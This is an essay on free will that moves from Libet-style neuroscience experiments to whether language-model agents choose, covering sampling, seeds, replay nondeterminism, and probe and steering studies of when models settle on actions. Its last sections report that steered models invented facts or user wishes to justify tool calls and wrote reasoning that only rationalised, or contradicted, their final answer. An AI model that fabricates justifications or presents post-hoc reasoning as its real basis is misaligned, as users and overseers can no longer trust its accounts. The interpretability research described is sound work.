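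With the values that fitted people's waiting times, the model also closely matched the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people who did Libet's task. In the model, activity constantly drifts towards and away from the threshold, which led to the new prediction that people should respond faster to a sudden signal when their activity is already close to the threshold.

To test this, the experimenters interrupted 13 people at random times with a click that told them to press the button at once. The fastest third of responses followed a more negative voltage in the half-second before the click than the slowest third did. The participants could not predict the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. They also reported any click that came just as they were about to move, and the experimenters left those trials out.

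Schurger and colleagues place the commitment about 150 milliseconds before the button press, when activity in the motor cortex becomes stronger on the side that controls the moving hand. On average, their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press. If both figures are right, Libet's gap disappears. However, the model does not explain the urge, and Schurger and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the readiness potential could come from such fluctuations.

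### Objections to the accumulator model

*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) points out that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly. Researchers infer them because the model fits the data, but another model, the linear ballistic accumulator, fits about as well without any fluctuations during the wait. In it, chance sets a starting level and a rate of climb at the beginning of each trial, and activity then rises in a straight line to the threshold. The model also predicts the result with the clicks, since a person whose activity has climbed further will respond faster.

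Bogler and colleagues call this an "early decision" model because the time of the movement is settled at the beginning of the trial. But settling the time does not commit the person to moving. A rate of climb may determine when she will move if nothing intervenes, but she could still stop the climb before it reaches the threshold, as many players in the duel seem to have done.

They also argue that researchers have exaggerated the role of noise in Schurger's model. By the time *x* crosses the threshold, the steady push has contributed 0.7 units on average, and the noise has contributed none. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random numbers are centred on zero, so their average contribution has to be about zero, however much they matter on a given trial. With the 2012 values, the model would never reach the threshold without noise, and noise accounts for all the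 differences in waiting time.

Bogler and colleagues have a stronger case against the common description of the model, in which the push first brings activity near the threshold and noise then carries it across. More than half of the model's movements happen within the first five seconds, while the push is still raising the average level. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) presents a later version of the model with noise that changes more slowly, as real brain activity does. The objection is even stronger for this version, because the push alone would carry activity to 0.167, well past the threshold of about 0.126. Noise affects when the movement occurs, but the model would move without it.

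Other evidence suggests that the build-up to a self-initiated movement is a fairly consistent process, not just unstructured noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip ahead while they waited for a target to appear on a screen, and compared this with skipping on instruction. Brain recordings became more alike across trials before both kinds of action, but more so when people chose the moment themselves. The commitment could still come late, since a process can be consistent without being irreversible.

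### Asking people whether they were preparing

The clock method relies on people remembering when an urge began. Some researchers instead interrupt people and ask whether they are already preparing to move. In one such study, a readiness potential appeared before the interruption only when people said yes, which suggested that the potential reflected a conscious intention. But the experimenters had asked people to move at once if they were preparing, so they could not distinguish people who were aware of preparing from those for whom it was too late to stop.

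In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) changed the instructions to separate the two groups. They recruited 24 students and analysed brain recordings from the 20 who showed a clear readiness potential. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. If they pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds of the tone, the experimenters assumed it had already been too late to stop the movement.

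A readiness potential came before these unstoppable presses, but the voltage before the tone was no different whether students said they had been preparing or not. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When the experimenters grouped the unstoppable presses with the "yes" answers, they got a result similar to the earlier one. These results are good evidence that the early part of the readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention.

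The students' answers may have reflected other brain activity. Brain rhythms of 12 to 20 cycles per second were weaker over the motor cortex before "yes" answers than before "no" answers, although this difference was inconclusive on one of the two statistical tests.

Gavenas and colleagues also compared several models. Schurger's accumulator matched the recordings best, but only if students judged whether they were preparing by noticing which way their brain activity moved just after the tone. The ballistic model failed because activity that climbs in a straight line after the tone must have been climbing before it. This is some evidence against the ballistic model, but it depends on the assumption that students' answers came from the activity behind the readiness potential. When the experimenters dropped that assumption and assigned the answers at random, every model predicted the lack of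 a difference.

### Slides that change by themselves

*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, an *eLife* preprint by Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, compared waits that ended in a movement with similar waits that did not, which none of the experiments above did. Fifteen people each viewed between 350 and 1,400 photographs of nature. On half the trials, they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture. On the other half, the picture changed by itself after a delay drawn from that person's own viewing times. Before each trial, participants saw a word on the screen indicating which kind it would be.

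On the usual average, brain activity built up slowly from about 1.1 seconds before the press, by one common measure. The experimenters then used a machine-learning program to try to tell trials with a press from trials without one, based on half a second of brain activity at a time. Its score was how often it would rank a random trial with a press above a random trial without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score stayed near 0.5 until about 0.1 seconds before the press, then rose steeply to 0.87 just after it.

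When the experimenters used the older method and compared activity before the press with earlier activity in the same trial, the program seemed to succeed a second or two sooner. It did the same with simulated noise that contained no sign of a decision. Slowly changing signals always look different from a few seconds before, so this early success does not show that the brain has committed to anything. The same criticism applies to Fried's result.

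The journal's reviewers praised the design but doubted how much could be concluded from the program's failure to predict movements earlier. A program that detects the large changes around a movement may still miss small ones half a second before it. The study had only fifteen participants, and the program's average score was slightly above 0.5 before the last tenth of a second, though not by a statistically significant amount. The reviewers also questioned how the team had processed the recordings, which might have hidden weak signals. The two kinds of trial also differed in whether people moved, so the experiment tracks movement more directly than intention.

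The reviewers also worried that the half-second windows blur the timing, because a score at 0.1 seconds before the press uses activity from as early as 0.6 seconds before. This is a smaller problem, since the program did little better than guess from a window that ended 0.2 seconds before the press, even though that window contained most of the same activity.

A more serious doubt is that scalp recordings could miss an early commitment about when to press the button, since they may miss even a standing intention to press it. An announcement at the start of each trial told people whether they would press, so button and automatic trials must have differed somewhere in their brains for the whole wait. Yet the program could barely detect that difference for most of that time. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that an early commitment might exist in the activity of individual neurons. Their experiment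 still removes the main reason for believing in one, because the slow build-up that seemed to reveal it does not predict movement.

### What the timing can tell us

Finding out whether the brain commits early or late would not show whether determinism is true, because the commitment would have causes either way. Schurger's model uses random numbers to represent noise in the brain, but that noise could be fully determined. Even a perfect prediction made half a second before a movement would not show that everything had been fixed a century earlier.

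The experiments bear more directly on whether conscious intentions matter. If the brain commits to a movement before the person consciously intends it, the intention can't have produced the commitment. Libet's data seemed to show such an early commitment, but they do so only if the brain commits when the readiness potential begins, and the evidence since then is mostly against that.

The inference has other weaknesses. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, point out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to do the task, before any readiness potential began. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Alfred Mele also distinguishes an urge to move from an intention. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, he uses reaction-time studies to argue that 200 milliseconds is long enough for a person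 to feel the urge, form an intention and have that intention start the movement.

Moving a finger for no reason is also a poor model of voting. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, people chose between non-profit organisations, either arbitrarily or by deliberating about a $1,000 donation. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. Other unconscious activity may still have prepared the deliberate choices, but the readiness potential is not evidence of it. The voter differs even more from Libet's participants, because she may have decided how to vote ten minutes before the chair's call. Her brain would then commit to raising her arm long after the decision that explains the movement.

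But a late commitment doesn't prove that conscious intentions move the body. The urge and the movement might both come from earlier brain activity, without the urge causing the movement. Timing alone can't rule this out, because a cause must also make a difference to its effect. The duel is better evidence of control, since turning the light red changed what people did, but it doesn't show that they had to be *conscious* of the light or of their intention to stop. To test that, experimenters would have to change whether an intention is conscious without changing the rest of the brain's preparation. Nobody knows how to do this in a person, though researchers can record and alter a language model's internal states while it runs.

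## Can an artificial agent be said to choose?

Many of today's artificial agents run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The network calculates its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called weights, that its developers adjusted during training. An agent can send an email, change a file or cast a vote by writing text that operates other software. Whether it chooses to do any of this depends partly on how its acts come about.

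### How a language-model agent acts

Suppose the program that votes on its owner's behalf is an agent of this kind. After reading the motion, it can either call a software tool that fetches its owner's latest instructions or answer immediately from the instructions it already has.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens next. The network receives one long text, called the context, which contains the motion, the agent's instructions, the list of tools and anything the agent has written so far. From this it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word, and a vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

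*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called the temperature.

A separate program, the decoder, then picks one token. It usually takes a number *u* between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains *u*.

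Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance when *T* is 1. One begins a tool call and has a probability of 0.7, and the other begins a direct answer and has a probability of 0.3. The tool call takes up the line from 0 to 0.7, and the direct answer takes up the rest. The generator produces 0.62, so the agent begins a tool call. If the generator had produced 0.75, the agent would have begun a direct answer.

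The decoder adds the token to the context, the network scores candidates for the next token, and the cycle repeats until the command is complete. Ordinary software then runs the command and adds the result to the context for the next round. A single token can therefore change the vote. Suppose the owner turned against the motion this morning. The agent will vote against it if it fetches her instructions and for it if it doesn't.

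The temperature can also change the act. When *T* is 2, the same scores give the tool call a probability of only about 0.604, so the same random number, 0.62, produces a direct answer. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely. At zero, the decoder picks that token without using a random number.

A standard network applies the same operations in the same order every time, so Hydari and Iqbal reject the idea that the network itself tries out lines of reasoning at random. When a model "reasons" in writing before it acts, the decoder picks the tokens of that reasoning in the same way as any others.

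### Replaying an act

Developers can restore the same weights, context and seed and run the agent again. If the arithmetic is also the same, the tool call again has a probability of 0.7, the generator again produces 0.62, and the agent again calls the tool. The context and the generator's state are then the same as in the first run, so the next token is too, and so on to the end of the output. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

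A thousand replays with the same seed would produce a thousand tool calls, while a thousand runs with different seeds would produce about 700, usually between 670 and 730. The mix of outcomes across different seeds resembles the mix in van Inwagen's replays of Alice's decision, which all start from exactly the same state. Runs with different seeds start from different states, because the seed is part of the agent's state, so the variation between them does not show that any of the acts was undetermined.

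A fixed seed and a temperature of zero usually aren't enough to get the same output every time from a commercial service, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that people often assume they are. The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

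Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the number of requests that a server processes together. This batch size changes with demand, and when it changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and all the text after it may then be different.

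In one test, the company asked a large language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The changed software was slower. In a separate test, its best version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

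This variation doesn't require chance inside the machine. If the server received exactly the same requests from all its users, it would give the same answers. One user's question is only part of what determines the answer, just as the state of the solar system was only part of what led a woman to stay outside and look at Sirius.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that outputs can change with the type and number of processors, which is a problem in finance, healthcare and law, where auditors may need an exact replay. Agents are even harder to replay because they depend on the outside world. A web page may have changed since the first run, or a database may respond too late. To replay a whole run, developers need a record of what every tool returned.

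### List's three conditions

An act that developers can repeat at will may seem to be the opposite of a choice. List argues that it could still be one. He proposes three conditions for free will, which are the same for people, animals and machines:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
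3. Causal control: those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List thinks that judges already make roughly this distinction. Someone who plans a crime meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who injures somebody doesn't.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need them to explain its behaviour. Dennett held that if we can usefully predict much of what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires, it is by definition an intentional system. List is more cautious. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as agency itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

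List argues that when we explain a system's act by its goals, we assume that it had alternatives. If we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we want to know why it went on rather than stopping, and if we answer by citing its goals, we treat stopping as an option. On List's account, what an agent can do is judged at the level of agency, so stopping can be a real option even if the hardware could have done only one thing.

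The voting agent seems to fit this account. Its context and probabilities are the same whether the next number is 0.62 or 0.75, so both acts are possible if we describe the agent without the generator's hidden state. But this openness may matter little, because the number that determines the act has nothing to do with the motion or the owner's wishes.

Causal control is easier to test in a program than in a person. Developers can restore the agent's state, keep the number at 0.62 and change one line of the context. If they add that the owner's instructions arrived a minute ago, the probability of a tool call might fall to 0.1, in which case 0.62 would produce a direct answer. A replay therefore differs from a recording of the agent's output, which would contain the tool call whatever the new line said.

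The random draw limits this control. On the difference-making account, an intention to call the tool must also lead to a tool call in similar circumstances. A probability of 0.7 does not meet this condition, because drawing 0.75 would have produced a direct answer from the same network computation. With that probability, the agent has at most an inclination to call the tool. Its control is clearest when its information and goals bring the probability of one act close to 1, because almost any number drawn would then produce that act.

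In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela went further, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He applied List's conditions to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and to "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone. He concluded that both seem to meet all three, because we can understand and predict what they do only by assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

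Martela calls this "functional" free will. In his paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he contrasts it with "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes. List would drop the distinction because it suggests that functional free will is second-rate. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agency.

Martela's case rests mainly on Voyager, because an imaginary drone can show only what we would say about a real one. List doesn't claim that any current system has free will. He argues that engineers have a reason to build systems with stable goals, because people would find them easier to understand, but this doesn't show that such systems exist.

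### The chess computer

List's conditions may seem too broad. A chess computer scores the legal moves and plays the best one. We could even describe a thermostat as turning on the heating because it "believes" the room is colder than it "wants".

List replies that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. For the chess computer, he thinks a simple rule that maps each position to the next would explain its behaviour just as well. For people, and perhaps for very complex AI systems, no such alternative is practical.

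This is convincing for the thermostat, because its behaviour depends on a single temperature, but less convincing for the chess computer. There are far too many chess positions for anyone to write out the rule case by case. In practice, we would say that the computer plays the move with the highest score, and List mentions in a footnote that a rule stated like this may not have eliminated choice at all. It would be simpler to say that the chess computer chooses in a very limited way, among legal moves and with one fixed goal. List already accepts that free will may come in degrees.

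List's appeal to practicality raises another difficulty. We may need to talk about an agent's goals only because we are bad at following the network's arithmetic, and a system should not lose its ability to choose when somebody invents a better way to read it. List can answer that if the agent really has states that work as goals, a better method will show how they work without making them disappear. But then researchers have to look for those states inside the system. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues for this, concluding that we must consider both a system's architecture and its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent.

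### Systems that act only when prompted

In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that we should not regard automated systems as acting on their own. He saw self-driving cars and automated weapons as partners in collaborations that humans "initiate, supervise, and manage". Van Lier applied this idea to chatbots in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023). The user writes a prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections, so the user and the model produce the text together.

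List replies that a system needs to make choices only while it is active. A hibernating animal is still an agent, although its agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline over a long period and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance.

Longer tasks also leave people less able to supervise each step. If one researcher gives dozens of agents a problem that takes several days, the researcher still initiates the work, as Nyholm would expect, but could hardly decide every step the agents take. Van Lier's description of a user who checks and corrects each answer would no longer apply.

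Needing a prompt is a poor reason to deny that something chooses, because a prompt rules out choice only if it leaves no alternatives. The voter raises her arm only when the chair calls for votes, and most employees work on tasks somebody else has assigned.

### Stricter requirements

Other writers set a higher standard for free will in machines. List quotes Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), who thought that free will requires "special internal states" found only in humans and perhaps superhuman beings. But they also accepted that some artificial agents could have chosen differently, and could have acted differently if they had. This is close to what many compatibilists mean by free will, so the remaining disagreement is about what the special states would add.

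Farnsworth (2017) suggested that the main obstacle for present-day robots is that none is a "Kantian whole", something whose parts exist for the sake of the whole and by means of it, as an animal's organs do. This may matter to whether a robot has goals of its own, since many of an animal's goals help to keep it alive. But it is harder to see why something would have to maintain its own parts to pick one of two options for a reason.

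Manuel and Lenore Blum (2022) defined free will as "the ability to violate physics" and concluded that a deterministic being in a deterministic world cannot have it. That definition would exclude the voter as well as the program. They also defined the *exercise* of free will as choosing between two or more options, and held that any animal or machine with a certain kind of computer-like brain can do this. Their view of choice is therefore closer to List's than their first definition suggests.

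Van Lier is mainly concerned with the word "agent", which Floridi and Sanders used for anything that starts a change in its surroundings. They said that in this respect a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "cause" or "force" would describe both equally well, and reserves "agent" for an entity that things can be "up to".

This idea comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle things that did not have to happen. An animal has to eat, but it settles when it goes to its food, how fast and by which route. Steward thinks nothing could settle anything in a deterministic world. By that standard, a program with a fixed seed would not be an agent, let alone a free one. To count a system as an agent, Van Lier requires only that things *appear* to be up to it. Such a system behaves in stable patterns, shaped by its nature, history and surroundings,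 but can always depart from them.

Van Lier leaves open whether language models qualify, and asks whether they can choose not to respond. They can't at the level of tokens, because the decoder must output one at every step. But an agent can write a refusal, or produce the token that ends the output. Similarly, the voter's neurons are always active, but she can still abstain. Van Lier also asks whether the stable patterns are the model's own or belong to the people whose writing it learned from. This is harder to answer, because a model trained to predict what people would write may have no settled way of acting of its own.

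### What each theory of free will implies

The main theories of free will disagree about the voting agent, and some of them could treat it differently if its random numbers were truly random. An engineer could replace the generator with a device that measures quantum events. The probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.3, but if quantum chance is real, no earlier event or state would determine which number came up. The table assumes that the agent has states that work as beliefs and desires.

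| Theory | Agent with a fixed seed | Agent with a true random source |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism that does not require alternatives | Can be free if its acts come from its own process and respond to reasons | No advantage |
| Compatibilism that requires alternatives | Can be free if it would have acted otherwise had it so chosen or, for List, if both acts were possible at the level of agency | No advantage |
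| Noncausal libertarianism | Not free, because earlier events cause all its acts | Not free, because an uncaused number is not an act of will |
| Event-causal libertarianism | Not free, because its reasons and the seed leave only one outcome | Possibly free, if the chance is part of its own weighing of reasons |
| Agent-causal libertarianism | Not free, because earlier events settle what it does | Not free, unless the agent itself settles what the device leaves open |
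| Free-will scepticism | May choose, but does not deserve blame or praise | The same |

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) makes a compatibilist case for deterministic language models that emphasises responsiveness to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza test for this by keeping the process fixed and varying the reasons, which developers can actually do with a program. Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to see itself as a fair target of resentment and gratitude. A model can easily write that it sees itself this way, but that is not good evidence that it does.

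The two kinds of compatibilist may disagree about an agent whose training makes some act practically impossible for it. A similar dispute concerns Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when the Church asked him to take back his criticisms. In some of his work, Dennett treated this as a free choice without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values. If an agent always refuses to forge votes, Dennett's view would let us call the refusal free without asking whether the agent could have done otherwise. List's view would first require us to show that forging them was a real option for the agent.

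Adding true randomness would make the agent's behaviour impossible to predict with certainty. *Free will as structured unpredictability* defines free will as a capacity for meaningful choices that go beyond deterministic prediction. A language model that used a quantum device to draw random numbers could come close to meeting that definition, since its probabilities would depend on what it had read and nobody could foresee the number drawn. But only the number would be unpredictable, and it would give the agent no more control. Predictable behaviour can also be free. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic one, but he still chooses it.

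For an event-causal libertarian, it matters where the chance comes in. A separate quantum device is much like the receiver in Shabo's argument, which sits in Alice's brain and lets a distant particle settle whether she lies. An engineer could instead make the network's own calculations noisy, so that the scores for the two acts fluctuated as the agent weighed them. That would be closer to Kane's picture of competing efforts in a brain, but the agent would face the same problem of luck as people do. It would also fall short of Balaguer's account as it stands, which requires conscious reasons and roughly even odds.

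Agent causation would be easier to look for in a computer than in a brain. If the agent could overrule the draw, the log would sometimes show an action that didn't match the number drawn, such as a direct answer after a draw of 0.62. An engineer would look for a fault. A believer in agent causation could reply that the agent influences the quantum device instead, but Pereboom's objection about matching the physical odds would apply to the device as it does to neurons.

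### What it adds that other people made the agent

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against List that a goal developers write into a system is not the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. The paper, which draws on Kane, calls what List's conditions capture "functional autonomy". It argues that free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values.

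If the objection is only about where goals come from, it applies to people too, since the voter did not choose the upbringing that her values came from. The ability to revise goals is a better way to distinguish people from machines, because many people come to question what their parents taught them. But people who never question it still make choices. An agent that cannot change its ultimate goals may be less free than one that can, but it may still choose how to pursue them.

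The makers do add a second party with plans and, often, continuing control. Developers can return a model to the state it was in yesterday or rewrite its character overnight, which parents cannot do to a child. In this respect an AI agent is more like Jones, with Black standing by to intervene, than like Ernie, whom Diana leaves alone for thirty years. But Black's presence does not stop Jones from deciding for his own reasons, and the same could be true of an agent whose developers could intervene but don't.

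### Choosing and being responsible

Even if the agent chooses how to vote, it may not be morally responsible for its vote. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, because responsibility also requires the ability to understand moral considerations. List told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that chimpanzees probably have some form of free will but that we don't hold them morally responsible. Van Lier similarly compares a cat that scratches the couch with a twelve-year-old who writes on the wall. We blame only the child, because we expect her to understand why it was wrong.

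Carroll raised the further problem that a short prompt can give a language model a very different personality. List agreed that this matters, because we hold people responsible for their past actions on the assumption that they are still the same person. He suggested that if a model's attitudes are very unstable, the agent may exist only briefly, and there may be nothing left to hold responsible by the time anyone complains. He added that some systems are more stable than others and that some companies work hard on stability.

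Martela thinks that responsibility may move from developers to the agents themselves. *The Pragmatist Approach* warns that this would let companies avoid blame by claiming that "the system decided, not us". The danger is real, but we can avoid it without denying that the system decided anything. If Diana shares the blame for what Ernie does, developers can share it for what their agents do, whether or not those agents are free. A company that gives an agent the power to vote can also have software check each command before it takes effect. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such checks for any agent whose actions have serious consequences.

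Replay can help to divide the blame. Suppose that the voting agent answers without fetching its owner's new instructions and votes against her wishes. With a complete log, investigators can rerun the episode with a different random number, a lower temperature or a clearer instruction, and see which change alters the vote. The random number is the only one of the three that nobody chose.

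## When does a language model settle what it will do?

Replaying the voting agent with one line of its context changed can show what its vote depends on, but not when the agent settled on fetching its owner's instructions. Many agents now write out their reasoning before they act. The reasoning might produce the choice, or the network might already be so likely to choose one act before it starts writing that the reasoning only justifies it.

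Researchers who run a language model on their own computers can record all of its internal activity. They can also read an internal state before the model writes anything, rerun the model with that state altered, and see whether what it does changes. Neuroscientists who study when a brain settles on a movement can record only a small part of the brain's activity, and they can't return the brain to an earlier state to run it again with one thing changed.

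### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for that token. These lists are the model's activations. In gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, each list contains 2,880 numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads some fact from these lists. To build one for tool calls, researchers take four steps:

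1. They run the model on many requests and save its activation at one layer, just before it starts to write.
2. They label each run according to whether the model went on to call a tool.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for runs with a tool call and low for the others.
4. They test the weights on requests that they did not use in step 3.

The usual score is the one used in the experiment with nature photographs, where 0.5 is what guessing would get and 1 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly.

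A high score shows that the activation predicts the act, but not that it helps to produce it. Steering tests that. Let **μ**₊ be the average activation in runs with a tool call and **μ**₋ the average in runs without one. The difference, **v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, is a direction that leads from one group towards the other. The researchers then run the model again and replace an activation **h** with

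**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards a tool call and a negative α pushes away from one. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to an activation of (1, 2) would give (2, 1.5), and the later layers would continue from there.

### Tool calls before the first written word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two models trained to reason in writing, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The requests came from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, in which the model has to decide whether any available tool suits the request. Before the models wrote their first token of reasoning, probes predicted whether they would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and test and above 0.95 in three.

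About 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they returned to almost 1 by the end. A probe read the same decision at the start and the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

The steering experiment used 100 new requests for each direction of change. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed when the models reasoned before acting.

| Model and test | Change | Weakest steering | Middle | Strongest |
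|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Tool call to none | 10 | 26 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | None to tool call | 16 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Tool call to none | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | None to tool call | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Tool call to none | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | None to tool call | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Tool call to none | 9 | 27 | 58 |
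| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | None to tool call | 29 | 52 | 79 |

The values of α were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30 because the activations were larger. As a check, the experimenters also steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, which changed no decisions.

When steering changed a decision, the model often justified the new one in its written reasoning. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play songs. With steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusted volume, speculated about what the user might want, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they gave the same classification to 58 of the tool calls that steering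 added. They classified 53 of these as cases where Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default settings or user wishes to support the call.

These results are good evidence that a tendency to call a tool exists before the reasoning, but weaker evidence that the decision does. Before the decoder draws its first random number, the activations depend only on the context, so they are the same in every run apart from rounding. Suppose the voting agent fetches its instructions in 70 out of 100 runs with the same context. No probe could distinguish those 70 runs from the other 30 before the agent started to write. At that point the network has at most a tendency to fetch the instructions, and the tokens that follow settle whether it does.

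The probes may also have detected features of the request rather than a decision about it. Requests in When2Call can come with no tools, and a program that checked for this could predict the outcome in those cases without access to the model.

The steering experiment has a similar weakness. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the request and while it wrote. The steering could therefore have changed the final choice directly or by changing the reasoning. With the reasoning switched off, the strongest steering added tool calls in 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, compared with 62 per cent when the model reasoned. This suggests that the reasoning played some part, although switching it off also left fewer tokens for the steering to act on.

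### Answers that come before their explanations

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on yes-or-no questions. The models could follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning. They judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a claim about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the probes read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began.

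Every score on anachronisms and social judgements was at least 0.988. Scores on sport ranged from 0.808 to 0.961. They were lower on logical deduction, from 0.688 to 0.878, and written reasoning also helped most on that task. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4 per cent of the logic questions right without written reasoning and 89.6 per cent with it, while its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed.

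Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, no more than 20 per cent of the answers changed. But when they replaced the reasoning with a flawed argument for the opposite answer, the models changed between 52 and 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms. A model can therefore have an answer ready before it reasons and still change it when the written reasoning supports a different one.

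Steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers than steering along random directions of the same size. Random directions also changed some answers, and at high strengths they often changed about half, as we would expect if the model had started answering at random. The difference was clearest in the larger models, because random directions disturbed them less.

Some steered models wrote a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted their reasoning. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues take such contradictions as a sign that steering can change the answer without acting through the reasoning. They accept, however, that they were still steering the model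 when it wrote its answer, so the steering may simply have pushed it towards one of the two options.

The method worked much worse on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason. The probe's score exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model relies more on what it has written. Training in reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two reasoning models. They could also predict gpt-oss-20b's tool calls early, but the early readings matched the late ones less often than in their two main models.

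### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a decision that formed much later. They gave Qwen3-8B the beginning of a group conversation and asked whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. They also trained a classifier on the conversation's text alone, to measure how much they could predict without looking inside the model.

Before the reasoning began, a probe scored 0.664 and the text classifier scored 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe's score stayed at about that level until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent then trained a copy of the model to answer immediately, and a probe at the same early position in that copy scored 0.997.

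The probe's late score may only show that it detected a conclusion the model had already written, since models often state what they will do by the end of their reasoning. In full conversations, unlike in the short extracts used for the main test, the activations contained a modest early sign of the decision.

Mendi and Bent changed the model's reasoning rather than steering the model. Cutting the reasoning off halfway altered 27.7 per cent of the decisions, and replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length altered 40.3 per cent. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format rather than from losing the second half. The first half of the real reasoning kept more decisions in place than the filler did, so its content had a modest influence.

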